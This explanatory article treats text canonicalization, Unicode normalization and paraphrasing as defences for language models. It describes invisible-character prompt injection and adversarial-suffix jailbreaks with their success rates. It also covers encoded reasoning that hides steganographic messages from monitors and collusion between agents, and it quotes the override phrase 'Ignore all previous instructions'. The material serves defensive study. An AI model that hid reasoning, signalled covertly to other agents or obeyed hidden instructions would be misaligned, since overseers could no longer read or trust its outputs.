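# Canonicalization and normalization as a defence in AI systems: what rewriting text removes, what it leaves, and what it costs

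## What does it mean to canonicalize text, and why might it make an AI system safer?

Canonicalization converts data that can take several forms into one agreed form. For example, 2/4, 3/6 and 1/2 stand for the same number, and schoolchildren learn to write them all as 1/2. Software does something similar with file names, web addresses and text, mostly so that a program can tell whether two items match by comparing them directly. Conversion by fixed rules, especially of single characters, is usually called normalization.

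In AI systems, canonicalization can also serve as a defence. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text from users, web pages and other programs, and writes text in reply. Some of that text carries more than a human reader can see, such as invisible characters, strings that an attacker's search program has tuned to override the model's training, or messages hidden in the choice of words. A defender who cannot recognise every such trick can still rewrite the text before anyone relies on it. The rewrite is meant to keep the meaning and remove the hidden content, but it can lose some of the meaning or leave some of the hidden content in place.

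### One word in three encodings

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software follows, assigns each character or control sign a number called a code point, and a font supplies the visible shape. Different code points can produce the same shape. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) gives the example of Å, which has one code point as a letter and another as the symbol for the ångström, a unit of length. A writer can also build it from a plain A followed by a separate ring accent. All three look alike when displayed correctly.

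Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to discuss an unannounced product named Århus. A filter checks each incoming message for that word, which it stores as five code points. If a message has the A and the ring as separate characters, the word has six code points and the filter finds no match. The chatbot, whose training text very likely contained both spellings, then receives the message and answers the question. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ, an older Apple file system stored file names in roughly this decomposed form, so a sender could cause the mismatch by accident by copying the word from a file name. An attacker could cause it on purpose. The remedy is to convert both the message and the filter's copy of the word to the same spelling before comparing them.

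That works because the Unicode standard defines the three spellings as equivalent, but it does not do so for all text that looks alike. CircleID's *IDN and Homographs Spoofing* records a web address that passed for paypal.com with a Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one. Such look-alike characters are called homoglyphs, and Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, stresses that they have different code points and different meanings as characters. A canonicalizer that followed Unicode's definition of equivalence would leave the real and fake addresses as different strings. Whoever builds a canonicalizer therefore has to decide first which texts count as the same.

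### Equivalence classes and canonical forms

Mathematicians express that decision as an equivalence relation, written x ~ y for "x counts as the same as y". Every text must be equivalent to itself, the relation must hold in both directions, and it must carry over: if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. A relation with these properties divides all possible texts into equivalence classes, groups whose members are equivalent to one another and to nothing outside the group. The three spellings of Århus make up one small class. A canonicalizer is then a function c that satisfies two conditions:

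- c(x) ~ x, so the output stays in the class of the input;
- if x ~ y, then c(x) = c(y), so every member of a class gets the same output.

The condition c(x) ~ x ensures that the output keeps the meaning of the input. Without it, a program that replaced every message with "hello" would qualify. The defence comes from requiring the same output for all equivalent inputs. A sender who can choose freely between two equivalent spellings can convey one bit per choice to an accomplice who is watching for it. After c has run, both spellings arrive as the same string, so the accomplice learns nothing from the choice.

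The two conditions together make c idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. Since c(x) ~ x, both texts must have the same output, so c(c(x)) = c(x). The Unicode Consortium lists idempotence among the design goals of its rules. In a large system, several components may each normalize the text they receive, and if a second pass could change it again, a filter might approve one string while the model received another. Idempotence also means that a text is in canonical form exactly when c leaves it unchanged, which gives a way to test for it. The property can fail in practice. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that in versions 3.0 to 4.0.1 of the Unicode standard, some exceptional strings needed two passes before they stopped changing, until a correction fixed this.

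### Same appearance, same string, same meaning

Whether two texts count as the same depends on when in the model's processing you compare them. Text enters as characters, and at that stage the natural standard is appearance, so two sequences of code points are equivalent if a reader should see no difference between them. Unicode's normalization forms are based on this idea, and a looser variant also merges some characters that look different in style.

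Before the model processes a string, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The same string can be split in many ways, so "unhappy" could become "un" and "happy", or "unh" and "appy". A tokenizer normally produces one particular split for a given string, called its canonical tokenization, but a model can process the others as well. Two tokenizations are equivalent here if they spell out the same string, so a defender can change the tokens without changing the text.

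The model then writes its output one token at a time. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then give the answer. Readers of either text care mostly about its meaning, not its code points or token boundaries, but sameness of meaning is far harder to define. No table of rules lists all the sentences that mean the same thing, so the rewriting is done by a paraphraser, a model that puts text into other words. Sameness of meaning is also not quite an equivalence relation, because it isn't reliably transitive. Twenty small rewordings can each seem harmless, yet the final text can differ plainly from the original.

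Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, tells of an American wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had treated the two words as equivalent, but the correspondents evidently had not. Anderson makes the general point in terms of compression: choosing one text to represent two loses information unless both mean the same thing.

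### Fixed rules, fresh paraphrases and votes

After deciding which texts to treat as equivalent, a defender still has to choose how to rewrite them. Fixed rules, as in the definition above, rewrite every text in an equivalence class to the same canonical form. They take little compute, they give the same result every time, and anyone can check them. But an attacker who knows the rules can compute the output in advance and design a text that survives the rewriting.

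A randomizing rewrite replaces the text with a random member of its class, such as a fresh paraphrase each time, instead of a single agreed form. In the ideal case, the probabilities depend only on the class, not on which member was received. The output then reveals nothing about the sender's choice of wording, just as with a canonical form, and the attacker can't predict it. Running the rewrite twice usually gives a different text from running it once, but the probabilities are the same, so a weaker kind of idempotence remains. Real paraphrasers only approximate this, because their output depends on the wording they receive and can keep some of the original's order and vocabulary.

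Randomized smoothing uses many versions of an input instead of choosing one. A program makes several copies, alters each at random, runs the model on all of them and combines the results, in the simplest case by majority vote. The approach suits attack strings that depend on their exact characters, because a few random changes may break them, while an ordinary question stays readable with a few typos. It relies on a loose equivalence, in which a slightly damaged text still counts as the same request.

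*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) applies the Condorcet jury theorem to committees of different models. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the committee grows if the members err independently and each is right more than half the time. The same reasoning applies to altered copies of one prompt, so adding copies makes the defence more reliable if most alterations disable the attack, but makes the wrong result more certain if the attack survives most of them. Each copy also requires another run of the model.

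### Where a rewrite can go, and against what

The most obvious place to canonicalize text is the user's prompt. The typical threat there is the adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Cruder disguises are also common. Maloyan sorted successful attacks from a 2024 competition, in which the models sat behind several layers of filters, and found forbidden words split into pieces and text converted into character codes. Maloyan names input normalization as one countermeasure. The full set of layers reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the unwanted output, from 90% to between 15% and 25%, but this figure does not isolate the effect of normalization. Canonicalization can also work on meaning rather than characters. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a system that supports more than 100 languages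 and translates every non-English prompt into English before its detectors examine it. The detectors then need to recognize harmful requests only in English, though they also inherit any translation errors.

Models also read documents that their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and files that a search tool retrieves. An attacker can plant instructions in these using invisible characters, so that a person who checks the page sees nothing wrong. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models follow such instructions. Graves gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since succeeded by newer ones, trivia questions with an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and collected 8,308 responses. Without tools or a hint that hidden text was present, the models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code, they followed it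 in 0% to 11% of cases. With the tool and an explicit hint about the encoding, Claude Opus 4 followed it every time for one of the two encodings. The figures without the hint apply to an attacker who controls only a web page, because that attacker cannot supply the hint. Outsiders might be able to supply it in systems where they also write the descriptions of the model's tools.

Developers can also rewrite a model's own chain of thought, which they read, or have another model read, to catch bad intentions before they become actions. The threat is encoded reasoning, in which the wording carries reasoning steps that its plain meaning does not. This would be a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) distinguishes messages hidden in characters from messages hidden in language.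 Invisible characters leave the displayed text unchanged, while a message hidden in word choice alters the wording but keeps the content. Character rules can remove invisible characters, but a defender has to paraphrase the text to remove a message hidden in choices such as "big" or "large".

The same holds for messages between agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, often in teams. Two agents that should check each other might instead coordinate through signals that an overseer takes for ordinary phrasing. A paraphraser between them would keep the content of each message but change its exact form.

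Training data is the earliest point at which rewriting can help. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and a preference or fault of the first model could pass to the new one through text that never mentions it. Developers can paraphrase the data before training to try to remove such a trait while keeping what the new model is meant to learn. The trait may have entered the text unintentionally, and no human reader can point to it there.

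### Wardens and normalizers

Computer scientists worked on hidden messages and ambiguous input long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without it leaking the data to the program's owner. He called a channel covert if nobody intended it to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. The term is now often used more widely, for any feature of a message that carries information its overseers do not expect. Lampson's list of possible leaks includes an example of this wider kind, a program that encodes data in the bill it issues. Restricting the form of the bill is effectively canonicalization, and Lampson noted that it could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating the leak would take more drastic measures.

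Ten years later the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the subject's standard story, the prisoners' problem. Alice and Bob are in jail, planning an escape. Every message between them passes through the warden, Willy, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted, so they have to hide the plan in innocent-looking text. Anderson recounts the serious application Simmons had in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities, and each had to make sure that the other's equipment reported the number of missiles without secretly revealing their location.

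Anderson distinguishes a passive warden, who only watches and raises the alarm, from an active warden, who alters what passes through. The wartime censors were active wardens. Without needing to find a code, they rephrased telegrams, deleted the rows of X's in love letters, moved the hands of watches in the post and replaced loose stamps with others. Every rewriting defence for language models acts as an active warden by altering text somewhere along its path.

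Network engineers came to the same technique because they needed to remove ambiguity. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic into an organisation for signs of attack. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, described how an attacker can send two conflicting versions of the same stretch of data. Some computers keep the version that arrives first and others keep the later one, so the detector cannot determine which text its target will assemble. As in the Århus example, the checker and the recipient interpret one input differently. They proposed a traffic normalizer, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites it so that only one interpretation is left. It can replace the later copy with the original data, so that the detector and the target receive the same thing. They identified more than 70 such corrections. Other researchers invented the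 same idea at the same time and called it protocol scrubbing.

Some of the corrections interfered with legitimate uses of the network. Each packet of data carries a counter that limits how many stages it can travel, and when the value is low, the detector can't determine whether the packet will arrive. Raising the counter fixes this but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that depends on low values. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site. They also conceded that a normalizer can do little to stop covert channels between two computers if an attacker controls both. The same limit would largely apply to two colluding AI agents.

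*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes data that has an exact specification from data that does not. Network protocols have one, so a warden can work out which parts of a packet carry no legitimate meaning and overwrite them, with high assurance that this removes certain hidden channels. Pictures have no such specification, so the warden can only add noise, up to the point where people begin to object. The paper uses the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for the degree of fidelity that users still accept but hidden messages do not survive. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory set a similar goal for its wardens, which was to preserve the open communication and remove anything extraneous or ambiguous. Both cases apply to text for a language model, because a written standard defines its code points but not its wording.

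For wording, then, the warden's chances depend on how well the hidden part can be separated from the open part. Anderson argued that an active warden can block a channel completely if the two separate cleanly and his model of the communication is at least as good as the prisoners'. Often they don't separate cleanly. If Alice can alter some share of a picture without anyone noticing, Willy can alter as much himself, but he can't find the alterations that carry the message because he lacks the secret key that Bob uses to identify them. Willy can then lower the channel's capacity, the most information that can reliably get through it, but not to zero.

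## How much hidden information can a rewriting step remove in principle?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure how much information a warden like Willy can block. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of four equally likely words answers two such questions, so the choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If some of the words are likelier than others, the choice is less uncertain and carries fewer bits on average. The general measure of this uncertainty is the entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each.

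Suppose Alice hides a secret S in a text X, the warden rewrites X as Y, and Bob reads Y. The mutual information between S and Y is the amount by which reading Y reduces Bob's uncertainty about the secret:

I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

Here H(S|Y) is Bob's uncertainty about the secret after he reads the text. The mutual information ranges from zero, when Bob learns nothing about the secret from Y, to H(S), when he can work it out exactly. If Alice and Bob share a key, the calculation has to assume that Bob has it, because an encrypted secret can look like noise to everyone else.

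Channel capacity describes the sender's best case, which is the highest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. Shannon proved that long, well-designed codes can get as close as desired to this rate with almost no errors, and that no code can reliably exceed it. A defender who knows the capacity that remains after a rewrite doesn't need to guess which code the sender uses.

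By the data-processing inequality, then, I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X). A rewriter that sees only the text can remove information about the secret but cannot add any, even by making random choices. The bound can fail if the paraphraser is a copy of the sending model and has read the same private documents, because it could then put information about the secret into Y that X never contained. The inequality also doesn't guarantee any reduction, since a program that copies its input satisfies it.

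### Twenty places, four words each

If a writer can choose among four interchangeable words, such as "quick", "fast", "rapid" and "swift", at each of 20 places in a message, the message has 4²⁰ possible versions, about a trillion. The choice of version can carry up to 40 bits, enough for five letters at the usual eight bits each.

A deterministic canonicalizer that always writes "fast" leaves 0 bits there, because the output is the same whatever Alice chose. Now replace it with a random paraphraser that keeps the original word 10% of the time and otherwise draws one of the four at random. Alice's word comes out 32.5% of the time, counting the draws that hit it by luck, and each of the others 22.5% of the time. Bob started with 2 bits of uncertainty about each place and still has about 1.98, so the leak is about 0.02 bits per place and 0.4 per message. The same calculation for other paraphrasers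 gives:

| Chance of keeping the original word | Bits per place | Bits per message | Bits per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 40 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.4 | about 400 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.1 | about 100 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance of keeping a word is already low, halving it cuts the leak to about a quarter, so a thorough paraphraser is much better than a fairly thorough one. But a leak of 0.4 bits per message still lets Alice communicate with Bob. If she repeats one choice in every place of 50 messages, Bob will see her word about 325 times and each alternative about 225 times, so he will almost always identify her choice correctly. This repetition sends only 2 bits in 50 messages, where the capacity would allow about 20. Over 1,000 messages the limit is roughly 400 bits, more than the length of a standard 256-bit encryption key. Real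 paraphrasers leak too. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured a limit of about 3 bits per kilobyte, at which a megabyte of text could carry some 3,000 bits.

This adding up assumes that the two sides have agreed on a code and can keep their places in it. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that the warden does much better when the channel has no secret key, for example when Alice and Bob are still trying to exchange one. The number of errors needed to derail such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent text or picture that carries the message. A cover 100 times as long needs at most about ten times as many errors, so a warden who alters a fixed share of the cover can derail the channel more easily as the cover gets longer. Spreading the message out,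 which helps Alice in the 20-word example, makes transmission less robust without a key.

### What the rewrite has to keep

Suppose the same message also makes five points whose order doesn't matter. Alice can arrange them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so the order can carry up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. That is about 17 times as much information as the wording can still carry after random paraphrasing. Neither the canonicalizer nor the random paraphraser changes the order, since both work word by word.

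The defender could remove the 6.9 bits by sorting the points alphabetically, provided their order is arbitrary, which it isn't in a proof or a set of instructions. Alice can then hide information in her choice of points. If she chooses five of eight suitable points, there are 56 possible selections, which can carry up to 5.8 bits. A rewrite that altered the selection would change what the message says, so it would no longer be a paraphrase.

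Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, turned this into a general bound. They assume that a model writes by first picking a meaning and then picking words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and resamples the words, so the remaining hidden capacity is at most the entropy of the meaning. They argue that senders will fall short of this bound in practice, partly because readers can't always infer the meaning from the words. For example, "She has wings" could describe a bird or be a metaphor.

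The bound is reassuring for a question with one acceptable answer, but much less so for an open-ended report, where a model has many reasonable things to say. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026), which seeks certified limits on hidden signals between agents, similarly finds that the leak grows with log₂ of the number of valid alternatives unless a fixed rule picks among them.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) show a signal of this kind surviving a rewrite. They trained a language model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to decide on each loan from the summary. In one version, the model interpreted education and work history favourably for English applicants and unfavourably for Welsh ones in its summaries, without naming the nationality. It read this signal correctly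 in every case, even after an aggressive paraphraser had rewritten the summaries so that 83% of the two-word sequences were new. The signal survived because the slant was part of the meaning, which the paraphraser kept. The researchers planted the signal, so the result doesn't show how often models develop such signals by themselves.

### How much damage users will accept

A warden could always reduce the capacity to zero by deleting the message. In practice, the warden distorts the text only down to its minimal requisite fidelity, which is the lowest fidelity that users will still accept.

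Let D be the largest distortion that users accept, and let C(D) be the smallest capacity that the warden can leave without exceeding D. A larger D still allows every rewrite that a smaller D allows, so C(D) never rises as D grows. Fisk and colleagues also required that hidden messages not survive at this limit, which is often possible in network packets. In prose, C(D) may still be well above zero at the largest distortion users accept.

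In another version of the loan-summary experiment, Anwar and colleagues put the signal in the headings, using capitals for one group and lower case for the other. A gentle paraphrasing prompt preserved the content of 97% of the summaries checked across all versions of the experiment, but it left the heading signal fully readable. The aggressive prompt cut the accuracy of decisions based on that signal from 100% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the checked summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. A simple rule that puts all headings in lower case would have removed this signal with almost no damage to the content, but the defender would have had to think of headings first.

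Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, treat the same contest as a game with limits on how far the message may change in its symbols and in its meaning. The hider first commits to a scheme Q, and the rewriter answers with the permitted attack A that hurts it most. The capacity is

C = max over Q of min over A of J(Q, A)

The payoff J is the information the received meaning gives about the hider's codeword, minus the information the codeword must share with the original content. Both terms apply when the receiver has the key and the rewriter doesn't.

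Meaning doesn't always offer more room for hidden information than symbols do, even though the slanted loan summaries survived paraphrasing well. Huo and Xiang show that if the model allows no extra tolerance for changes in meaning, grouping symbols into classes of synonyms can't raise the capacity above that of the classical theory, and in their worked examples grouping lowers it. Meaning had the advantage in the loan experiment because the paraphraser could change the words freely but had to leave the slant alone. The theory also assumes that every symbol belongs to exactly one class of synonyms, which isn't true of human language.

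### Why meaning has no perfect canonical form

A perfect canonicalizer for meaning would give two texts the same output exactly when they mean the same thing. Language models write a lot of code, and for computer programs such a canonicalizer is provably impossible if "mean the same thing" is defined as "behave the same way".

For any program P, we can write a second program, Q, that runs P without showing its output and then prints "done". Q behaves like a program that runs forever and prints nothing exactly when P never stops, so comparing the canonical forms of these two programs would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. A perfect canonicalizer for programs therefore can't exist, and neither can one for all texts, since texts can contain programs.

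Partial canonicalizers are still possible, but they merge fewer texts than an ideal one would. For example, a code formatter can standardise spacing, and another tool can rename variables in order of appearance. If a canonicalizer turns the members of one equivalence class into m different outputs instead of one, the choice of output can still carry up to log₂ m bits.

In ordinary language, nobody can say exactly where one equivalence class ends and another begins. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, calls natural-language equivalence "inherently fuzzy" and describes an experiment that illustrates this. A model rewrote sentences so that each evoked one of eight colours through its associations, which encodes 3 bits per sentence. To suggest red, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". A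 second model identified the intended colour 95.7% of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Paraphrasing reduced the estimated capacity from about 39 to about 14 bits per kilobyte.

The bloodshed can reasonably be read as decoration or as a fact about the project. A paraphraser that takes the first reading will drop it, while one that takes the second will keep it, probably in other words that still suggest red. One family of models did all the encoding, decoding and paraphrasing in this test, so the figures may not apply to other combinations, but any paraphraser would face the same ambiguity.

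### Counting usefulness instead of bits

Bits measure how much a text could tell an ideal reader, whatever the information is about. Anwar and colleagues measure hidden information by what it lets a reader do. They compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both the same task, once with the suspect text and once without it. If U is the best average score that each can achieve, the steganographic gap is

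gap = [U(receiver, with text) − U(receiver, without)] − [U(sentinel, with text) − U(sentinel, without)]

A positive gap means the text helps the receiver more than the sentinel. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the share of the useful content that the sentinel can't use.

In one test, researchers trained models to track a series of coin flips while writing code words for heads and tails in their reasoning. Reading this reasoning raised the accuracy of the receiver, the model with the largest codebook, by 52 percentage points. A sentinel given half of the code words gained 37 points from the same text, which is 15 points less, a gap equal to 29% of the receiver's gain. The gap rose to 92% of the receiver's gain when the sentinel was given none of the code words.

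This measure ranks leaks differently from a bit count. One hidden bit that lets an agent detect whether anyone is checking its work could produce a large gap. A long serial number that a company hides in its model's output to identify the source would produce no gap on a task unrelated to the text's origin. The measure also needs no sample of known innocent text for comparison. Older definitions do, and such a sample is hard to obtain for a model's reasoning because the auditor would first have to know which reasoning was innocent.

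The data-processing inequality also doesn't limit how useful a rewrite can make information. Translating a French text into English adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it makes the text much more useful to someone who reads only English. A rewrite can likewise make hidden content more usable, which is dangerous if a careless paraphraser decodes it for a receiver who couldn't. But this also gives the defender a second way to close the gap, which is to expose the content to the sentinel instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues' paraphraser learned to do this through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

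Anwar and colleagues prove that a text can have a gap of zero and still contain hidden information. Suppose the hidden bit encodes whether the right answer is the same as or the opposite of some random signal that the receiver will see later. The signal is missing during the audit, so the receiver gains nothing from the bit even if it decodes it perfectly. Once the signal arrives, the receiver can combine it with the bit to get the answer. They also prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, some text has a gap of zero on every task in the list and a positive gap on a task outside it. A gap can also appear when nobody has hidden anything, if the sentinel is simply less capable than the receiver.

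A capacity bound avoids these blind spots because it covers every use a receiver could make of the text, now or later. But computing it requires knowing the probabilities with which the rewriter turns each input into each output. Those probabilities were given for the 20-word message. For a paraphraser working on free text, researchers have to estimate the leak by testing particular codes, and a code they didn't try may get more information through.

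## Which hidden characters does Unicode normalization remove, and which does it leave?

Unicode normalization merges different encodings of the same character, but it doesn't delete invisible characters, and it leaves most homoglyphs unchanged. Its purpose is to let programs compare and search text reliably, not to stop attacks. Because the Unicode standard gives exact rules, a defender can look up what normalization does to any code point, whereas a defender who paraphrases text can only estimate what gets through.

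### The four normalization forms

Unicode treats two encodings as canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look the same, as the three encodings of Å do. Compatibility equivalence is looser, and Moe and Roald (2026) point out in *Stringalign* that characters equivalent in this sense can differ in both appearance and meaning. For example, a superscript 2 is equivalent to an ordinary 2 under the looser rules, so a program that applies them turns 10² into 102.

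Under either kind of equivalence, the program can decompose or compose the text. To decompose it, the program splits every character into as many parts as possible and sorts the accents on each letter into a fixed order. To compose it, the program does the same and then rejoins the parts where Unicode's rules provide a single character for them. The four resulting forms are NFD (decomposed) and NFC (composed), which use canonical equivalence, and NFKD and NFKC, which use compatibility equivalence. The K stands for "compatibility" because C already stands for "composed".

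The sorting step can remove messages hidden in the order of a letter's marks. The Vietnamese letter ộ has one mark above it and one below, and a writer can store them in either order without changing how the letter looks. That choice could carry one hidden bit per letter. All four normalization forms sort the marks the same way, which removes the bit.

The table below gives the result of each form for five characters. "U+" introduces a code point, written in base 16.

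| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accented letter é (U+00E9) | unchanged | e + accent (U+0065 U+0301) | unchanged | e + accent (U+0065 U+0301) |
| Ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | f + i | f + i |
| Mathematical letter 𝔗 (U+1D517) | unchanged | unchanged | T | T |
| Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

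The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text, because the K forms lose information. It prefers NFKC for identifiers such as user names, especially where security matters. NFKC is also useful in a filter that looks for forbidden words, because someone could otherwise evade the filter by writing a word in mathematical letters.

None of the forms changes the last two characters, because both have legitimate uses. The Cyrillic а belongs to a different alphabet from the Latin a, and a rule that merged them would corrupt ordinary Russian. The zero-width space marks places where a line may break, which is useful in languages such as Thai that don't put spaces between words.

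All four forms also leave two groups of invisible characters in place. Tag characters are invisible copies of the basic keyboard characters. Unicode introduced them to label the language of a text, but their main use now is encoding a few flag emojis. Variation selectors set which version of the preceding character is displayed, such as a plain or a coloured check mark. After an ordinary letter, they usually have no visible effect.

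### Deleting the invisible and mapping the look-alikes

A defender therefore needs one more step for invisible characters and another for homoglyphs. Unicode marks many characters as "default ignorable", meaning that software without special support for them should display nothing. This property covers zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors, so cleaning software can use it to decide which invisible characters to delete. But some legitimate text needs these characters. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and emojis.

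Cleanup rules that sound equivalent can miss some hidden characters. Developers often tidy up whitespace, but in an example from the documentation of disarm, an open-source text cleaner, two zero-width characters remain afterwards because Unicode doesn't class them as whitespace. Another common rule, deleting all "format characters", removes zero-width spaces and tag characters but leaves variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, along with accents.

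*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) presents a detector of AI-written text. Its cleaner replaces homoglyphs from a table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, decomposes the text with NFKD, removes accents, recomposes the text with NFC, deletes format characters and then collapses whitespace. Homoglyphs need their own step because decomposition doesn't replace them. The step that removes accents may miss variation selectors, depending on which function the software uses to recognise accents, because some common ones don't count the selectors.

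The main resource for homoglyphs is a table in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2021), which maps about 6,565 characters to the characters they resemble. A program replaces each character in a string according to the table to produce a "skeleton", and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. For example, paypal.com and a version with a Cyrillic "a" have the same skeleton, so a program can detect the imitation.

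The Consortium intended the table for detecting security problems, mainly in identifiers, not for rewriting text. The blogger paultendo makes the same distinction in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table also changes ordinary characters, turning the letter m into r and n, and the digit 1 into a lower-case L. This does no harm when a program only compares two skeletons, because both strings go through the same changes. But a chatbot given the skeleton of a question about "11 mm" would receive "ll rnrn" and have to work out what it meant.

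Cleaners that pass text on therefore use only part of the table, such as the entries that map non-Latin letters to Latin ones. They also have to reconcile the table with NFKC. The table maps the long s (ſ) of old books to f because the two look alike, while NFKC correctly maps it to s, so the output can depend on which step comes first.

### Why language models are exposed

Most of these characters are invisible on screen, but a tokenizer normally keeps them. If it has no token for a character, it typically makes tokens from the bytes that encode the character. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, tested all 256 variation selectors on six models' tokenizers, including GPT-4's. With every tokenizer, more than 90% of the selectors each became a fixed block of three or four tokens. A prompt that looks like a short question could therefore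 give the model thousands of additional tokens to process.

Those tokens can affect the model even if they don't spell anything. Gao and colleagues took 50 harmful requests and used an automated search to find an invisible adversarial suffix for each. They tested four open models, all now old, and counted a success only when GPT-4 gave the response the highest score for harmfulness. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on two of the models, 98% on a third and 80% on Llama 3.1 8B. Randomly chosen variation selectors succeeded 0% to 28% of the time, so most of the effect came from the search rather than the mere presence of strange characters.

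Such a suffix contains no hidden message, so a detector that tried to decode one would find nothing. Deleting the variation selectors still works because it restores the original request. Without a suffix, three of the models gave no harmful responses that met the threshold, and the fourth gave such responses to 12% of the requests.

### Invisible instructions by model and encoding

Invisible characters can also spell out an instruction, as in the trivia test that Graves ran in March 2026. The test used 30 questions and two encodings, one with two kinds of zero-width character as binary digits and the other with tag characters. For each encoding there were four conditions:

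- no hint that hidden text was present;
- a hint that named the characters;
- a full explanation of the encoding;
- the same explanation, with a hidden instruction worded as an attack ("Ignore all previous instructions").

Adding a control condition with no hidden text brought the total to 270 test cases. Graves ran each case several times on each model, with and without a tool for running Python code. The table gives the share of responses that contained only the answer in the hidden instruction. All figures are averages over the four conditions, and the figures for each encoding also combine the runs with and without the tool.

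| Model | Without tool | With tool | Zero-width characters | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Three of the four conditions included a hint, so these averages mostly measure whether a model can decode the text when given a hint. The tool made such a difference because models used it to write short programs that converted the invisible characters into readable ones. This matters for agents, which often have such a tool.

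GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions encoded in tag characters, but with the tool and a hint it followed those encoded in zero-width characters in about 70% of cases. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions in tag characters more often than those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain the contrast, but did not test this. A filter tuned to one company's models may therefore fail after a switch to another's. An attacker could also include both encodings in the same text.

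Wording the hidden instruction as an attack made Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to follow it, probably because they had been trained to resist such phrases. But the same wording raised Sonnet 4's compliance from 43.7% to 59.6%, so training against suspicious wording is an unreliable substitute for removing the hidden characters. Graves recommends removing them before the text reaches the model, ideally in the tokenizer, though the experiment did not include a filter.

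### Tag characters in phishing emails

The largest documented use of tag characters outside the laboratory was a phishing campaign that targeted people rather than language models. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that its researchers found the campaign while searching email for hidden AI instructions. They had written a rule to detect tag characters as part of their work on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read. The first version kept flagging harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters, so they added an exception.

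On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count later peaked at 2.37 million. Around 96% of the messages came from senders that had finance-themed names and offered business loans and credit lines. Heavy use of tag characters continued for about three months, almost entirely on weekdays, then fell sharply after May 15.

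In the messages that Microsoft examined, the senders used tag characters to break up words, not to carry instructions. They placed a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for that exact string would miss it. The character can also mislead machine-learning filters, because the tokenizer may split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

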